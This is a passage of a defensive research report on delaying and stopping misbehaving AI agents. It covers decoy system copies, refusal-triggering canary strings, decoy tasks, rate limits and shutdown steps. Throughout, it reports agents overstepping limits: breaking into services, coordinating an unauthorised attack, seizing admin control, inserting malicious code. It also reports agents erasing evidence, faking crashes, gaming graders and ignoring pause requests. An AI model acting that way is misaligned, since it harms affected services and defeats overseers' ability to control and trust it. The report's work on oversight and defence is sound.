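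| Attacker and tasks | Real target compromised without a defence | With decoys and the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 CVE-Bench tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

Nine of the 40 defended ARTEX tasks in the second row had no valid run. ARTEX had compromised 30 of the others without a defence. It compromised none of those 30 when they were defended, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 12 per cent. The Opus result is the less independent of the two, because the designers had already watched that model attack those tasks.

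ARTEX still broke into the copy on 14 of the 40 tasks and 12 of the 20. Without a defence, it broke into the real target on 20 and 15. It also reported planted secrets as genuine, which Opus never did. This happened on ten of the 60 tasks and would have given ARTEX's owner false results.

The timing is the study's most useful result for operators. The router typically confirmed ARTEX after five or six requests, within 20 to 27 seconds. On the new tasks, ARTEX then kept attacking for a median of almost 25 minutes, about as long as its time limit allowed. Responders would have received the alert in the first half-minute and had the rest of the run to act, while ARTEX could not reach the real application. A decoy that only doubles the length of an attack gives them far less time.

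The remaining risk is in the time before the router confirms the attacker, which is when all the successful attacks on the real target happened. The planning agent named the truly vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans, so in the other cases the defence relied on the attacker first touching a decoy or attacking some other predicted place. In one run, ARTEX sent more than 31,000 requests before the router confirmed it as an attacker. They did no harm because they all went to an address that did not exist, but that many requests to the vulnerable part could have done harm.

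Roh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the copy with blocking a confirmed attacker, which might have protected the real application just as well with fewer resources. The argument for the copy is that a blocked agent can detect immediately that its approach has failed and try again from another address, whereas an agent that appears to be making progress has no reason to switch. That seems plausible, but in these tests each attacker had a single known connection and could not change its identity. On the open internet, an attacker that switched to a new address would be treated as a normal client again.

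The router might also confirm an innocent visitor. A customer who ended up on the copy would place orders that nobody received. After each of the 117 runs with decoys, an ordinary program that follows links visited the application, and the router never confirmed it. But unlike real users, the program did not log in, search or upload anything.

An operator applying this to its own agent has one large advantage: it knows which requests come from the agent. After an ambiguous alert, the operator could switch the agent to copies of the systems it uses and let it continue working. If the alert turned out to be false, someone would have to transfer the agent's work back to the real systems.

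The copies would need to be better than those in the study, which stood in for a single web application that the attacker had never seen. An operator's agent may use a dozen connected systems and have weeks of experience with them. The switch must also cover everything the agent can reach. For instance, if the agent still has a connection to an outside service and a working key for it, it can do real harm from inside the copy.

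### Strings that make a model refuse

Tracebit's first context bombs rely on a model's safety training and on the filters that some companies add when they run models for customers. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had used the same weakness in 2025 by adding a question about explosives to a login message, which led the model to reply that it could not help.

Cox reported much stronger evidence in July 2026 from Tracebit, which sells the canaries used in the test. The test ran in an Amazon cloud environment with about 300 resources and ten possible routes of attack. In half of the setups, one decoy secret contained a short text on a subject that the model would refuse to discuss. With this text, the share of runs in which the agent gained administrator rights fell from 57 to 5 per cent across all models, and the share in which it completed at least one of the ten attacks fell from 91 to 15 per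 cent.

| Model | What the agent achieved | Without the string | With the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Administrator rights | 93% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Administrator rights | 64% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any attack | 90% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro | Any attack | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Any attack | 80% | 22% |

Each model and setup had only about 15 runs, so the true rate could be almost one in five even where the result was 0 per cent. The drop is still far too large to be chance. The strongest attackers, Opus and Gemini, were the most affected, although stronger models usually resist decoys better. They were probably more vulnerable because the string exploits their safety training and does not need to deceive them about their surroundings.

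The subject has to match the model. Texts on dangerous biology stopped Opus and Gemini, while Chinese models running on Chinese companies' services responded to subjects politically sensitive in China. Strings that worked in a short conversation usually failed in the middle of an attack, after the model had read tens of thousands of tokens of other material. Tracebit therefore tested many candidates in a simulated environment and kept those that worked there. Adding instructions meant to catch the model's attention often helped.

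*Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind attacks, points out that those instructions may become less effective because developers increasingly train models and build agent software to resist them. If a refusal comes from a company's filter, attackers can also avoid it by running the same model on their own machines. Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, expects more attackers to use locally run models that have no safeguards to trigger. Tracebit had not tested models with their safety training removed or any models from OpenAI, and it could not test Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because that model's safeguards prevented it.

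How much a refusal helps the defender depends on how long the agent stays stopped. An attacker who checks the logs can filter out the string or switch to another model, and may resume the attack within minutes. If nobody is watching the agent, it may stay stopped for hours. The canary alerts responders in either case. In Tracebit's tests, no agent completed an attack without triggering a canary.

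The agent also has to read the string before it reaches its goal. In the test, the most serious attacks required so much exploring that the agents nearly always came across the string first, but some agents completed a smaller attack before they found it.

If the operator still controls the agent, halting its process is simpler than using a refusal string and does not depend on how the model reacts. A refusal string would also stop any legitimate agent that read it. Cox suggests that companies avoid this by choosing strings aimed at models they don't use. That makes sense against outsiders' agents, but such a string would probably not stop the company's own agent if it misbehaved.

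## Giving the agent harmless work

After an alert, an operator can give its agent a decoy task through the agent's normal instructions and investigate while the agent is busy. The operator doesn't have to wait for the agent to come across a decoy on the network.

Nobody appears to have published a direct trial of this tactic, so we don't know how long it would delay an agent. The arguments for and against it are based on how agents have behaved when their instructions changed, when they could not finish a task, and when someone asked them to wait.

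### Changing the task and the access together

When the agent tidying up cloud accounts overnight begins copying keys, the operator could tell it to leave the accounts alone and write short descriptions of 400 old scripts, which it receives one at a time. The agent reads this instruction at its next step, but the operator would have to separately stop any copying script that is already running.

The agent can describe scripts without access to cloud accounts, so the operator can revoke its keys when assigning the new task. This is probably the best reason for assigning one. If the operator revokes the keys but doesn't replace the old task, the agent can no longer finish it, and agents in that position have sometimes become more dangerous.

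On 8 May 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on the internet, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent worked on it for a long time, and tried and failed to break into the company's software-package service to get outside access. Four days later, another agent was missing a file it needed for its task. Its note asking other agents to upload the file became the first post on an improvised message board. These are single cases from training, but both began when an agent doing ordinary work lacked access to something it needed.

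### What the agent is after

How an agent responds to a decoy task probably depends on why it is misbehaving. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader gives a model's work a score, called the reward, and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. A model trained this way may learn to pursue reward instead of what its developers intended. It should then readily accept harmless work, as long as it believes this work now earns reward.

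Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how strongly such beliefs affect a model's behaviour. They used versions of OpenAI's model o3 from an early and a late stage of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another copy on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing the task. They then gave each copy a coding task in which it could keep an explicit promise or break it to finish the work.

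| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues expect a reward-seeking model to work hard at passing a test, which a decoy task would rely on, and to put its effort elsewhere if something suggests that the test no longer counts.

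However, the researchers changed the models' beliefs through training, while an operator responding to an alert can only send a message. They avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt partly because a capable model might think it was being tested, and they show examples of this happening. They also worked mostly with coding tasks, and they warn that a model may seek reward in one setting but not in another.

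The operator also has to remove the reward for the old task. Greenblatt and his co-investigators had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 of OpenAI's agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in learning about or reaching the program that would score them. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail, but such a high number suggests that the original score still mattered a great deal to the agents days into the run. An operator should therefore tell the agent that the old task is closed and will not be scored, and make sure this is true.

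An agent pursuing a separate aim has less reason to care about the new task, though it may have reason to look cooperative. Anthropic has described simulations in which agents covertly changed code, and others in which they mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The scenarios were artificial, but they suggest that an agent can use assigned work to hide or advance a separate aim.

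Such an agent might do the minimum on the decoy task and continue its harmful work. If it spent one call in ten on the decoy, the harmful work would take only about 11 per cent longer. With a suitable rate limit, the agent could continue the harmful work only by visibly slowing down on the decoy. Suppose it may make six calls a minute and needs two for each script, one to read it and one to submit a description. If it describes three scripts a minute, it has no calls left for anything else. If it describes only one, it has four calls left, but responders can see that it is slow.

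Accepting the task does not clear the agent of suspicion either. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may seek approval to protect another goal, for example by avoiding changes to itself. Such a model would probably do the decoy task well as long as it thought someone was watching.

An agent that has misread its instructions may only need a correction. The cloud agent, for example, may have taken "tidy up" to include making spare copies of the keys. A decoy task would interrupt the copying but not correct the misunderstanding, so the agent might copy the keys again the next night.

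Better instructions seem to help in other cases too. In preliminary experiments after the July 2026 incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the software and instructions that customers get. Those instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds, but OpenAI changed the software at the same time, so the wording may account for only part of the improvement. Greenblatt found that agents in the incident often wrote that the attack was outside their task, so misreading was not the main problem there.

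### The danger of impossible work

An unsolvable problem looks like an ideal decoy task because the agent would never finish it. OpenAI's incident is a strong warning against using one. Before the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the evaluation the agents were taking. According to OpenAI, 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Task for task, that makes an unsolved one about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

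(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Part of this gap may exist only because an agent that solves its task stops running, so it has less time to find a message board. But OpenAI also found that agents tried riskier methods as they spent more effort on a task. Greenblatt reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30 to 40 per cent of its programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the scope of its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

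A similar case occurred in a test by the British government's AI Security Institute. According to a column in Newsday, an Anthropic model without its usual restrictions on hacking could not solve a security challenge by normal means. It posed as several software developers and tried to get malicious code into a public project. The institute's staff noticed and shut the test down.

This kind of escalation has also happened in routine work, although security tests may encourage it. During training, one of OpenAI's agents had to publish a post with a particular time on it on a practice social media site. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent took administrator control of its environment and changed the time there. It received a reward for this, which may have made similar behaviour more likely later.

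A task with no clear finishing point can be as bad as an impossible one. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had found the correct answer days earlier, but kept going because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had obtained it. A decoy task with vague success criteria could likewise lead an agent to investigate the grading.

These agents had very large budgets and reduced safeguards, and they encouraged one another. OpenAI calls this combination an outlier. An hour of closely watched work is less risky than several days of unwatched work. But the decoy task would go to an agent that the operator already suspects.

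### Designing the task

The incident suggests several rules for a decoy task, which the 400 scripts can illustrate.

- **The agent can solve it in steps.** At ten seconds a call and two calls a script, the agent describes 195 scripts in the 65 minutes that a response under OpenAI's limits might take. The other 205 leave a margin, and the operator can add more. Releasing them one at a time stops the agent from processing the whole set with a single command or dividing it among helpers.
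- **It needs no outside access.** Everything the agent needs comes with the task. OpenAI says it is hard to make sure that every one of its training problems can be solved as intended, because there are so many. An operator with two or three decoy tasks can run each from start to finish beforehand, under the same restrictions.
- **The agent may stop.** The instructions should say that it can report a broken script, ask a question or stop without penalty. OpenAI is extending its training to reward models for doing this when a task is broken or impossible.
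- **It contains nothing useful for harm.** The scripts must not include working passwords, addresses of internal systems or details of security flaws. The subject matters too. Greenblatt thinks that the ExploitGym tasks, which were about flaws in existing software, gave agents the idea of looking for other versions of that software, which led them to the package service.

A decoy task is also better without a tight deadline. During the incident, one agent paused because it doubted that it should run code on Hugging Face's systems. It continued after another agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. The approval may have mattered more than the deadline, but a decoy task doesn't need either.

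Someone should either check the agent's descriptions before anybody uses them or throw them away. An agent that mislabels transcripts for its own ends could just as easily call a dangerous script safe.

### The cost of deceiving the agent

An operator can assign a decoy task without saying anything false. If the company really wants descriptions of its old scripts, the order is genuine, and the operator hides only its reason for giving the order now. Inventing a customer, an emergency or a reward is a more serious deception.

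Most of the agents deceived may have done nothing wrong. If one alert in twenty is genuine, an operator that assigns a decoy task after every alert misleads 19 well-behaved agents for each misbehaving one. Each well-behaved agent loses time on its real work. If it keeps notes between tasks, it may also record the invented customer as real and act on that later.

Agents may then come to distrust their instructions. Forethought's research note *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) argues that models already have grounds for doubt, because people routinely lie to them in tests and developers control much of what they see. If agents learned that orders following an alert were often fake, they might also doubt a real order to leave the backups alone. They could learn this from their own notes, or from published accounts of the tactic in their training data.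 It is unknown how much a decoy task would reduce trust or how long it would delay an agent.

Forethought proposes that a company promise not to lie intentionally in any statement between a pair of special tags, apart from some narrow exceptions such as text used in early training. Only designated staff could use the tags, software would remove them from everyone else's messages, and an officer would review each use every quarter. Outside the tags, the company could still deceive models in tests, which Forethought considers valuable for learning how models behave. But it would not make false offers of cooperation to a model that did not know about the policy.

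Under these rules, an operator could assign an ordinary decoy task as long as the order did not carry the tags. The operator could not falsely promise a benefit for finishing the scripts to a model that was unaware of the policy. The draft also says that the company intends to compensate AI systems for harm caused by such deception, if the idea of harm applies to them. Forethought offers the draft as a rough proposal for discussion, not as any developer's policy.

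The draft builds on Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, which recommends concentrating on situations where honest negotiation would be most valuable to both sides. For some other subjects, *Being honest with AIs* describes a compromise in which models are told that part of what they have seen is false, but not which part. An operator could adapt this by stating in its standing instructions that it sometimes assigns unneeded work during security checks. Well-behaved agents would then know about the practice in general, but so would a misbehaving one.

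In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company says it will explain its reasoning and "tell Claude the things it needs to know about its situation". It also hopes that future models will see the document as an "honest and sincere attempt" to help Claude understand that situation. Neither statement rules out a decoy task in an emergency, but routine use would be hard to reconcile with them.

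The argument for deceiving the agent is that the agent may be deceiving the operator, and that an hour of pointless work is a minor harm if it keeps the agent away from customers' data. This is persuasive only if an honest order would work less well.

### Asking the agent to wait

The honest alternative to a decoy task is to tell the agent that a check is under way, that it should stop and leave everything as it is, and that the pause will not count against it. An agent that has misread its instructions has no reason to object. A reward-seeking agent has a reason to comply if waiting actually earns credit. An agent with an aim of its own may ignore the order, but it might also ignore a decoy task.

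Developers are also training models to accept orders to stop or pause. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude may disagree with such an order but should not use lies, sabotage or other illegitimate means to resist it. Anthropic admits that training may not produce the character it intends, so a badly trained model might still resist.

OpenAI's agents did not always wait when other agents asked them to. Some stopped when one called for a hold while it prepared to copy data from Hugging Face. Others continued, and one agent complained that its peers had "ignored our pause requests". An operator's order should carry more authority than a peer's message, provided the agent can tell who sent it. At least 19 of the agents began signing messages cryptographically after one accidentally posted under another's name, so they were evidently somewhat concerned about impostors. Forethought's tags could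 be a good way to authenticate a pause order.

These messages also show that agents will take on work that others give them. Of the 100 agents that Greenblatt's team examined in the busiest hour, 25 had joined the attack partly because of an assignment. But those assignments seemed likely to help them cheat on the evaluation, which most of them already wanted to do, so this is weak evidence that they would have agreed to describe old scripts.

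An operator could reward the agent for waiting. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues for openly giving models what they want when this takes few resources, as it might with a desire for reward. The models would have less to gain from working against their developers, and more reason to trust them. Developers would withhold the reward from a model they caught behaving dangerously. An operator should therefore offer the reward in every run, for stopping whenever asked, because an agent rewarded only after alerts could learn to cause them.

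Another advantage of a pause is that the operator can enforce it by halting the agent's loop, whatever the agent's motive. Pausing leaves the record and any unfinished work unchanged, so a false alarm only delays the work. A decoy task delays the real work just as long and keeps the agent running.

A decoy task may still be worth considering when an operator can instruct the agent but can't suspend it, or when its sudden silence would warn other agents. During the July incident, one agent failed to report back after a risky experiment, and within about ten minutes others were posting that it had probably gone for good. If the operator can't reach some agents in a group, keeping the rest visibly at work might give responders time to find the missing ones. But the agents at work could tell the others about their odd new assignment. To prevent this, the operator would first have to cut off their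 communication, and the others might notice that too.

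## When capable agents stay delayed

Delay tactics have had very uneven results against strong models. Planted text cost the agents in the AgentSnare study a call or two, while encrypted archives held GLM 5.3 for an extra 27 minutes on average. Four conditions explain most of the difference. A capable agent stays delayed if:

- it needs the resource that the defender has slowed
- it has no faster route to the harm
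- it can't find out cheaply that the delay is deliberate
- it can't pass that discovery on to other copies.

Nobody appears to have tested all four together, and a tactic does not always need all of them. Secrecy, for example, matters only when the agent has an alternative, because an agent that needs a slow service and cannot avoid it will wait even if it knows why it is slow.

### Needing the slowed resource

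Agents will go to a lot of trouble to get something useful. *Say Shibboleth* describes fake services that hand over something valuable only after the agent has met several demands. One offers deployment keys, but first makes the agent name its model, write a text to go with each request and wait while the service holds a call open. The purpose is to identify the attacker's model. On two such services, the method identified the right model out of 15 at least 90 per cent of the time, which was possible only because agents completed the steps. Models told to hide their identity still wrote the texts. However, the developers had tested the services on agents and revised them, so a defender's first attempt would probably do worse.

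The clearest counterexample is the small agent in Ghifiardi's test that found a real key on a diagnostic page. It didn't need the decoys and never touched them.

An agent can also stop needing the resource that delays it. A slow key store delays an agent that has to request every password, but not one that has already copied them. The operator has to slow the key store before the agent copies the passwords, or change the passwords so that the agent has to request them again.

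### Having no faster route

The isolated copy that Roh and colleagues built comes closest to leaving an agent with no other route. In a typical run, the copy handled more than 90 per cent of the requests from the attack framework ARTEX. The decoys apparently did not fool Claude Opus 4.8, which never handed in a planted secret in 80 runs with decoys. Yet it compromised the real application in only six of those runs, compared with 26 of 40 without a defence. Both attackers had instructions to distrust conveniently placed shortcuts but were not told whether decoys were present.

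The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it is to close every path. According to a newsletter from the decoy vendor Tracebit, the agents kept trying new paths while responders pieced together thousands of minor events. The path that worked was hidden among thousands that had failed, so a tarpit on any one path would have made little difference.

Roh and colleagues' defence also benefited from an attacker that tried many things. For 15 of the tasks ARTEX had solved without a defence, they could check whether the defender's plan had identified the real weakness. The plan had missed it in six, but each time ARTEX revealed itself by touching a decoy or attacking something else first.

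An operator can rarely list every route an agent might take, so slowing the step that all routes share is safer. An agent may have many ways to get a database password, but every deletion has to go through the database.

### Noticing a decoy and leaving it

An agent can notice a decoy and still attack it. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security vendor Horizon3.ai, summarises a large study of this behaviour by the company's researchers Prinos, Brush and Denton. They showed 21 models a total of 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as lists of files and records of web traffic. Each model had to mark which lines it would attack and which looked like traps. The researchers compared the results with those of 47 human security testers.

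The models attacked the traps 78.5 per cent of the time, while the people attacked them 37 per cent of the time. When a model had called something a trap in its reasoning, the model still attacked it 73.4 per cent of the time and avoided it only 20 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 98 per cent of the traps and attacked 73 per cent, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised 10 per cent and attacked 68 per cent. Across all the models, recognising more traps was barely correlated with avoiding them (the rank correlation was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). With only 21 models, though, the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

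One explanation is that attacking a suspected trap makes sense when an agent has nothing to lose. The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026), in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, points out that each model answered in a single turn, with no tools or memory. Marking a line took no time and had no consequences. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that one item might be a honeypot but was "worth probing", which is reasonable for an agent that can take a quick look and move on.

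A model may also detect a decoy internally and still keep working on it. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* reports that models internally distinguish impossible mathematics and coding questions from answerable ones but often answer the impossible ones anyway. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study did not test decoys and covered models of up to 70 billion weights.

The explanation matters because a curious agent will leave after a call or two, whereas one that doesn't act on its suspicions may stay for hours. Live tests have produced both behaviors. Agents in the AgentSnare study soon dropped the planted decoys, while GLM 5.3 kept requesting pages from a service it knew was endless. ARTEX sometimes recognized one decoy and believed another in the same report. In 110 valid runs with decoys, ten of its reports called something a decoy or trap, and five of those ten also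 presented a planted secret as genuine. In one case, the password it identified as a decoy and the secret it believed came from the same file. Roh and colleagues did not determine whether ARTEX had found the decoys it recognized before the ones it believed, so the reports don't show whether spotting one decoy made it more careful about the next.

The study by Prinos, Brush and Denton is therefore better evidence for canaries, which an agent has to touch only once, than for tarpits, which work only if it stays. Horizon3.ai similarly advises companies to use decoys mainly for detection. Decoys made the human testers target real weaknesses 22 per cent less often, but had no statistically clear effect on the models, which could mark both the decoys and the real weaknesses.

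### Agents that expect decoys

*Say Shibboleth* notes that explicit warnings can make an agent much more likely to recognize common honeypots. The warnings' effect on what the agent then does is less clear.

*Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) describes the Tularosa study, the best-known test of such warnings on people. One group attacked a network containing decoys, a second was only told there might be deception, a third got both the decoys and the warning, and a control group got neither. Tracebit repeated the study with AI agents. According to hrbrmstr, just telling the agents that decoys might be present sharply cut their success, with a big drop for Claude Opus 4.7. Brucato, who works for Tracebit, also reports that a warning can greatly reduce full compromises.

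This seems to conflict with the finding that models attack traps they have recognised. Perhaps an agent that distrusts everything in a live network also avoids real weaknesses, while a model marking lines in a list has no reason to be cautious. Prinos, Brush and Denton call for a follow-up study to find the cause.

If Tracebit's result holds up, an operator could tell its own agent that some of the credentials it finds will be fake. The warning would be honest and would make stray keys less attractive, but the agent might also hesitate over keys it is supposed to use.

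Wang and colleagues tested AgentSnare, the fake system that grows as an agent explores it, against an agent that was looking for decoys. This agent was Rouxii, a framework that runs on GPT-5.4 and is designed to detect deception and change its plans in response. The table compares Rouxii's results with those from their earlier runs, in which GPT-5.4 had no warning about decoys.

| Measure | Unwarned agent | Decoy-aware agent |
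|---|---|---|
| Share of all calls spent on the decoy | 37.7% | 39.6% |
| Share of calls after first entering the decoy | 45.0% | 50.2% |
| Completion claims that rested on decoy evidence | 96.5% (166 of 172) | 77.6% (236 of 304) |
| Applications exploited without a defence | 3 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Applications exploited with AgentSnare | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The decoy-aware agent spent at least as large a share of its calls on the decoy as the unwarned agent did. This is not very surprising, because an agent can hardly investigate a suspicious system without making calls to it. The decoy-aware agent's share was 39.6 per cent, which makes an attack about 1.7 times as long as it would be without the decoy, compared with 1.6 times for the unwarned agent.

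The warning had more effect on what the agent claimed. The unwarned agent made six claims that did not rest on decoy evidence, and the warned agent made 68. None of the 68 corresponded to a successful attack, but an agent that is harder to fool with fake evidence might have succeeded with a larger budget.

The zero is weaker evidence than it appears, because only three applications were at risk in the first place. Failing on all three is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 70 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, which exploited 13 of the 15 applications when they were undefended, would have been a much harder test of the defence. The unwarned runs also used different attack software, PentestGPT, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of expecting decoys.

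### Passing the discovery on

A delay that works on one agent may not work on the next copy if the first can describe it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents shared what they learned. METR traced how agents typically came across the unauthorised message board and then joined the attack. They could presumably have used the board to warn one another about a tarpit, though there is no report that they did.

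Tracebit's newsletter quotes a prediction from an OpenAI talk that attackers will "intentionally optimize and deploy agent collectives". One agent in such a collective could investigate each suspicious service while the others stayed away, so the defender would delay only that agent.

Sharing does not always help the attackers, however. In Roh and colleagues' study, all of ARTEX's runs used one installation with a persistent database. In 147 of 176 recorded runs, its tools returned records from other tasks, and in 22 of those they returned records of an earlier attempt on the same flaw. ARTEX still compromised no real application when the defence was in place, and the researchers could not tell whether the records had helped or misled it. If one run stores a planted secret as genuine, that record may well waste the next run's time too.

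Ghifiardi also tested groups of agents. In one test, his gateway cut off three agents within a minute of giving them a fake key. It refused their next 58 requests, while the other agents kept their access. None of the agents stole any records, but this is little evidence that the defence worked, because every attempt to export the records went to an address that did not exist.

An operator can make one copy's discovery of a decoy less useful to the others by giving each copy different decoys. Roh and colleagues generated new fake values for every run. An operator can also stop its agents from exchanging messages and clear the notes they carry between tasks. Neither measure keeps published descriptions of decoys out of later models' training data.

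### The effect of growing capability

Tracebit says it has already found more capable models harder to deceive, and it expects its research to enter training data soon. Its results support the first point, since GPT-6 Astra coped with all nine of Tracebit's techniques much better than weaker models did.

Older experiments seem to fit the same trend. In *Perry* (2025), an attacking agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent about 90 per cent of its commands on decoys, enough to make an attack ten times as long. AgentSnare, a more elaborate decoy, took between 38 and 59 per cent of the calls of four newer models. But the experiments used different networks and decoys, and Sonnet stole data in only two of ten runs even without decoys. It may have spent so many commands on decoys partly because it could make little progress elsewhere.

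In the AgentSnare test, the two models that exploited the most applications when no defence was in place were no better than the others at staying out of the decoy.

| Model | Applications exploited without a defence | Share of calls spent on AgentSnare |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 15 | 47.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 11 of 15 | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 15 | 37.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 of 15 | 55.7% |

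Prinos, Brush and Denton likewise found that leading models attacked traps about as readily as others.

Tracebit argues that deception will keep working. Attackers have to explore unfamiliar systems and follow promising leads, so Tracebit thinks training a model to attack well but ignore decoys will be very hard. As a vendor, Tracebit has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument has some merit because an agent that refused to open anything suspicious would miss many real weaknesses.

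The need to explore is a better reason to expect agents to touch decoys than to expect them to stay. An agent may have to open a file to find out what it is, but it doesn't have to spend an hour on it. A more capable agent could explore just as widely and give up on false leads sooner. If models already recognise traps but fail to act on that, further training might well teach them to. The argument also applies less to an operator's own agent, which has less need to explore.

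Researchers could test this disagreement by running successive models from one developer in the same environment, using decoys that none of the models could have read about. If exploration makes agents vulnerable, models that leave decoys sooner should also miss more real weaknesses. If capability protects them, newer models should lose less time to decoys and still find as many real weaknesses as older models do. Researchers would need to record how often each model touches a decoy separately from how long it stays. Comparing these decoys with published ones of the same kind would show how much of any resistance comes from training data.

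Tracebit compared how often 26 models gained extra privileges, and found that this was rare in early releases but routine for several newer ones. A similar comparison of how much time models lose to decoys would be more useful for judging delay. Until that exists, operators should expect decoys to stay useful for detecting agents longer than for delaying them.

### What an agent may do after discovering a decoy

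An agent that discovers a decoy may infer that someone is watching. It might then hurry to finish before anyone stops it, hide what it has done, or behave well until the monitoring ends. Researchers have seen agents hide things in other circumstances, but the rest is mostly conjecture.

An agent that expects a shutdown has a reason to take its most harmful step first. No published experiment appears to have measured whether discovering a decoy makes an agent hurry in this way. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, agents that had lost their access were still trying the same fake key minutes later, but they were running a small model, and a stronger one might have recognized the decoy. The possibility of hurrying is a reason to set a rate limit before the agent can discover the decoy.

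The evidence on hiding is more direct but mixed. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported in 2026 that agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions online during tests by the British government's AI Security Institute. Callahan (2026), in *UK AISI Finds Frontier Models Autonomously Chose Deception During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, counts 19 such actions in 122 runs. In one, Anthropic's Mythos 5 erased evidence after someone challenged it. By contrast, Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence in the company's own security incidents and sometimes tried to stop the task. None of these agents was reacting to a decoy or a delay.

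A blocked agent may also give a false account of itself. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) describes agents under rules that no response could satisfy. Some invented outside obstacles and presented them as fact. In the extreme case, an agent pretended that the whole system had crashed so that the user would give up. A badly designed delay could create a similar conflict, for example if an agent is told to finish within an hour and a rate limit makes this impossible. Responders should therefore confirm that an agent has stopped by checking its process and network traffic rather than relying on its messages.

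An agent with a long-term aim might do nothing suspicious until its access returns to normal. The tests on o3 showed that models can change their behaviour according to what they believe a grader wants, but did not examine whether a model would wait out an investigation. Good behaviour during the delay still gives responders the time they wanted. The danger is that they then take an hour of good behaviour as proof that the alert was false and restore the agent's access.

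### Delays that work in the open

A rate limit does not depend on deceiving the agent, so it avoids many of these problems. If agents can get keys from a key store only through a limiter that releases one a minute, even an agent that knows how the limiter works has to wait. The table compares the main tactics.

| Tactic | Effect if the agent knows about it | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit on something the agent needs | The limit still holds | The agent finds another route or takes the most harmful actions first |
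| Slow service that the agent needs | The delay still holds | The agent finds the same thing elsewhere |
| Optional maze, puzzle or fake system | The delay may end at once | The agent never enters it |
| Isolated copy of the real system | The real system stays protected, but the agent may stop or change its behaviour | The agent connects under a new identity |
| Decoy task | Depends on why the agent is misbehaving | The agent does the harmful work alongside it |

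Knowing about a rate limit can still help an agent, because it can choose how to use its allowance. In the earlier example, a limit of one secret a minute would have let OpenAI's agents read about 174 of 956 secrets. Suppose 50 of the 956 open something important. An agent that reads secrets in random order would get about nine of them. One that knows about the limit and can tell from the names which secrets matter could get all 50 in less than an hour. The operator should therefore set a much lower limit for the most valuable secrets.

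Openly limiting agents' speed also avoids deceiving the well-behaved ones. The operator can truthfully tell all its agents that they will be slowed down whenever staff are looking into an alert.

Decoys can still add to the delay from a rate limit. Suppose an agent needs 14 more minutes at full speed to do serious harm when the alert arrives, and the response takes 65 minutes. Cutting the agent to a sixth of its speed raises the 14 minutes to 84. A decoy that takes half its calls would double that to 168 minutes, but if the agent recognises the decoy immediately and leaves, it still needs only 84. An operator should set the rate limit so that it covers the response time on its own, and treat any time gained from a decoy as a margin for slow responses and unusually fast attacks.

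## Linking the delay to the shutdown

A rate limit that covers the response time helps only if someone uses that time to stop the agent. The operator therefore has to decide in advance what follows the slowdown, who does it, and what happens if nobody makes a decision.

### The order of steps

The table gives a procedure for an operator's own agent. The times are illustrative targets for a company that always has someone on call.

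| Step | Who or what acts | Time allowed | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alert | A monitor or canary pages the person on call | 1 minute to send, 5 more for a reply | Nobody acknowledges the page |
| 2. Reversible slowdown | Software that the agent can't reach | 5 seconds after the alert | Services still log the agent's actions at the old rate |
| 3. Isolation or diversion | Software for known routes, the person on call for others | 5 minutes | A connection from the agent reaches a real system |
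| 4. Revocation of credentials | The identity service and every service that accepts the keys | 2 minutes after the decision to stop | An old key still works somewhere |
| 5. Halt to the computation | The system that manages the machines | 1 more minute | The process is still running, or its actions still take effect |
| 6. Check for survivors | Responders and the owners of connected services | An hour for the first search, then weeks of monitoring | Activity from an account or job that nobody can explain |

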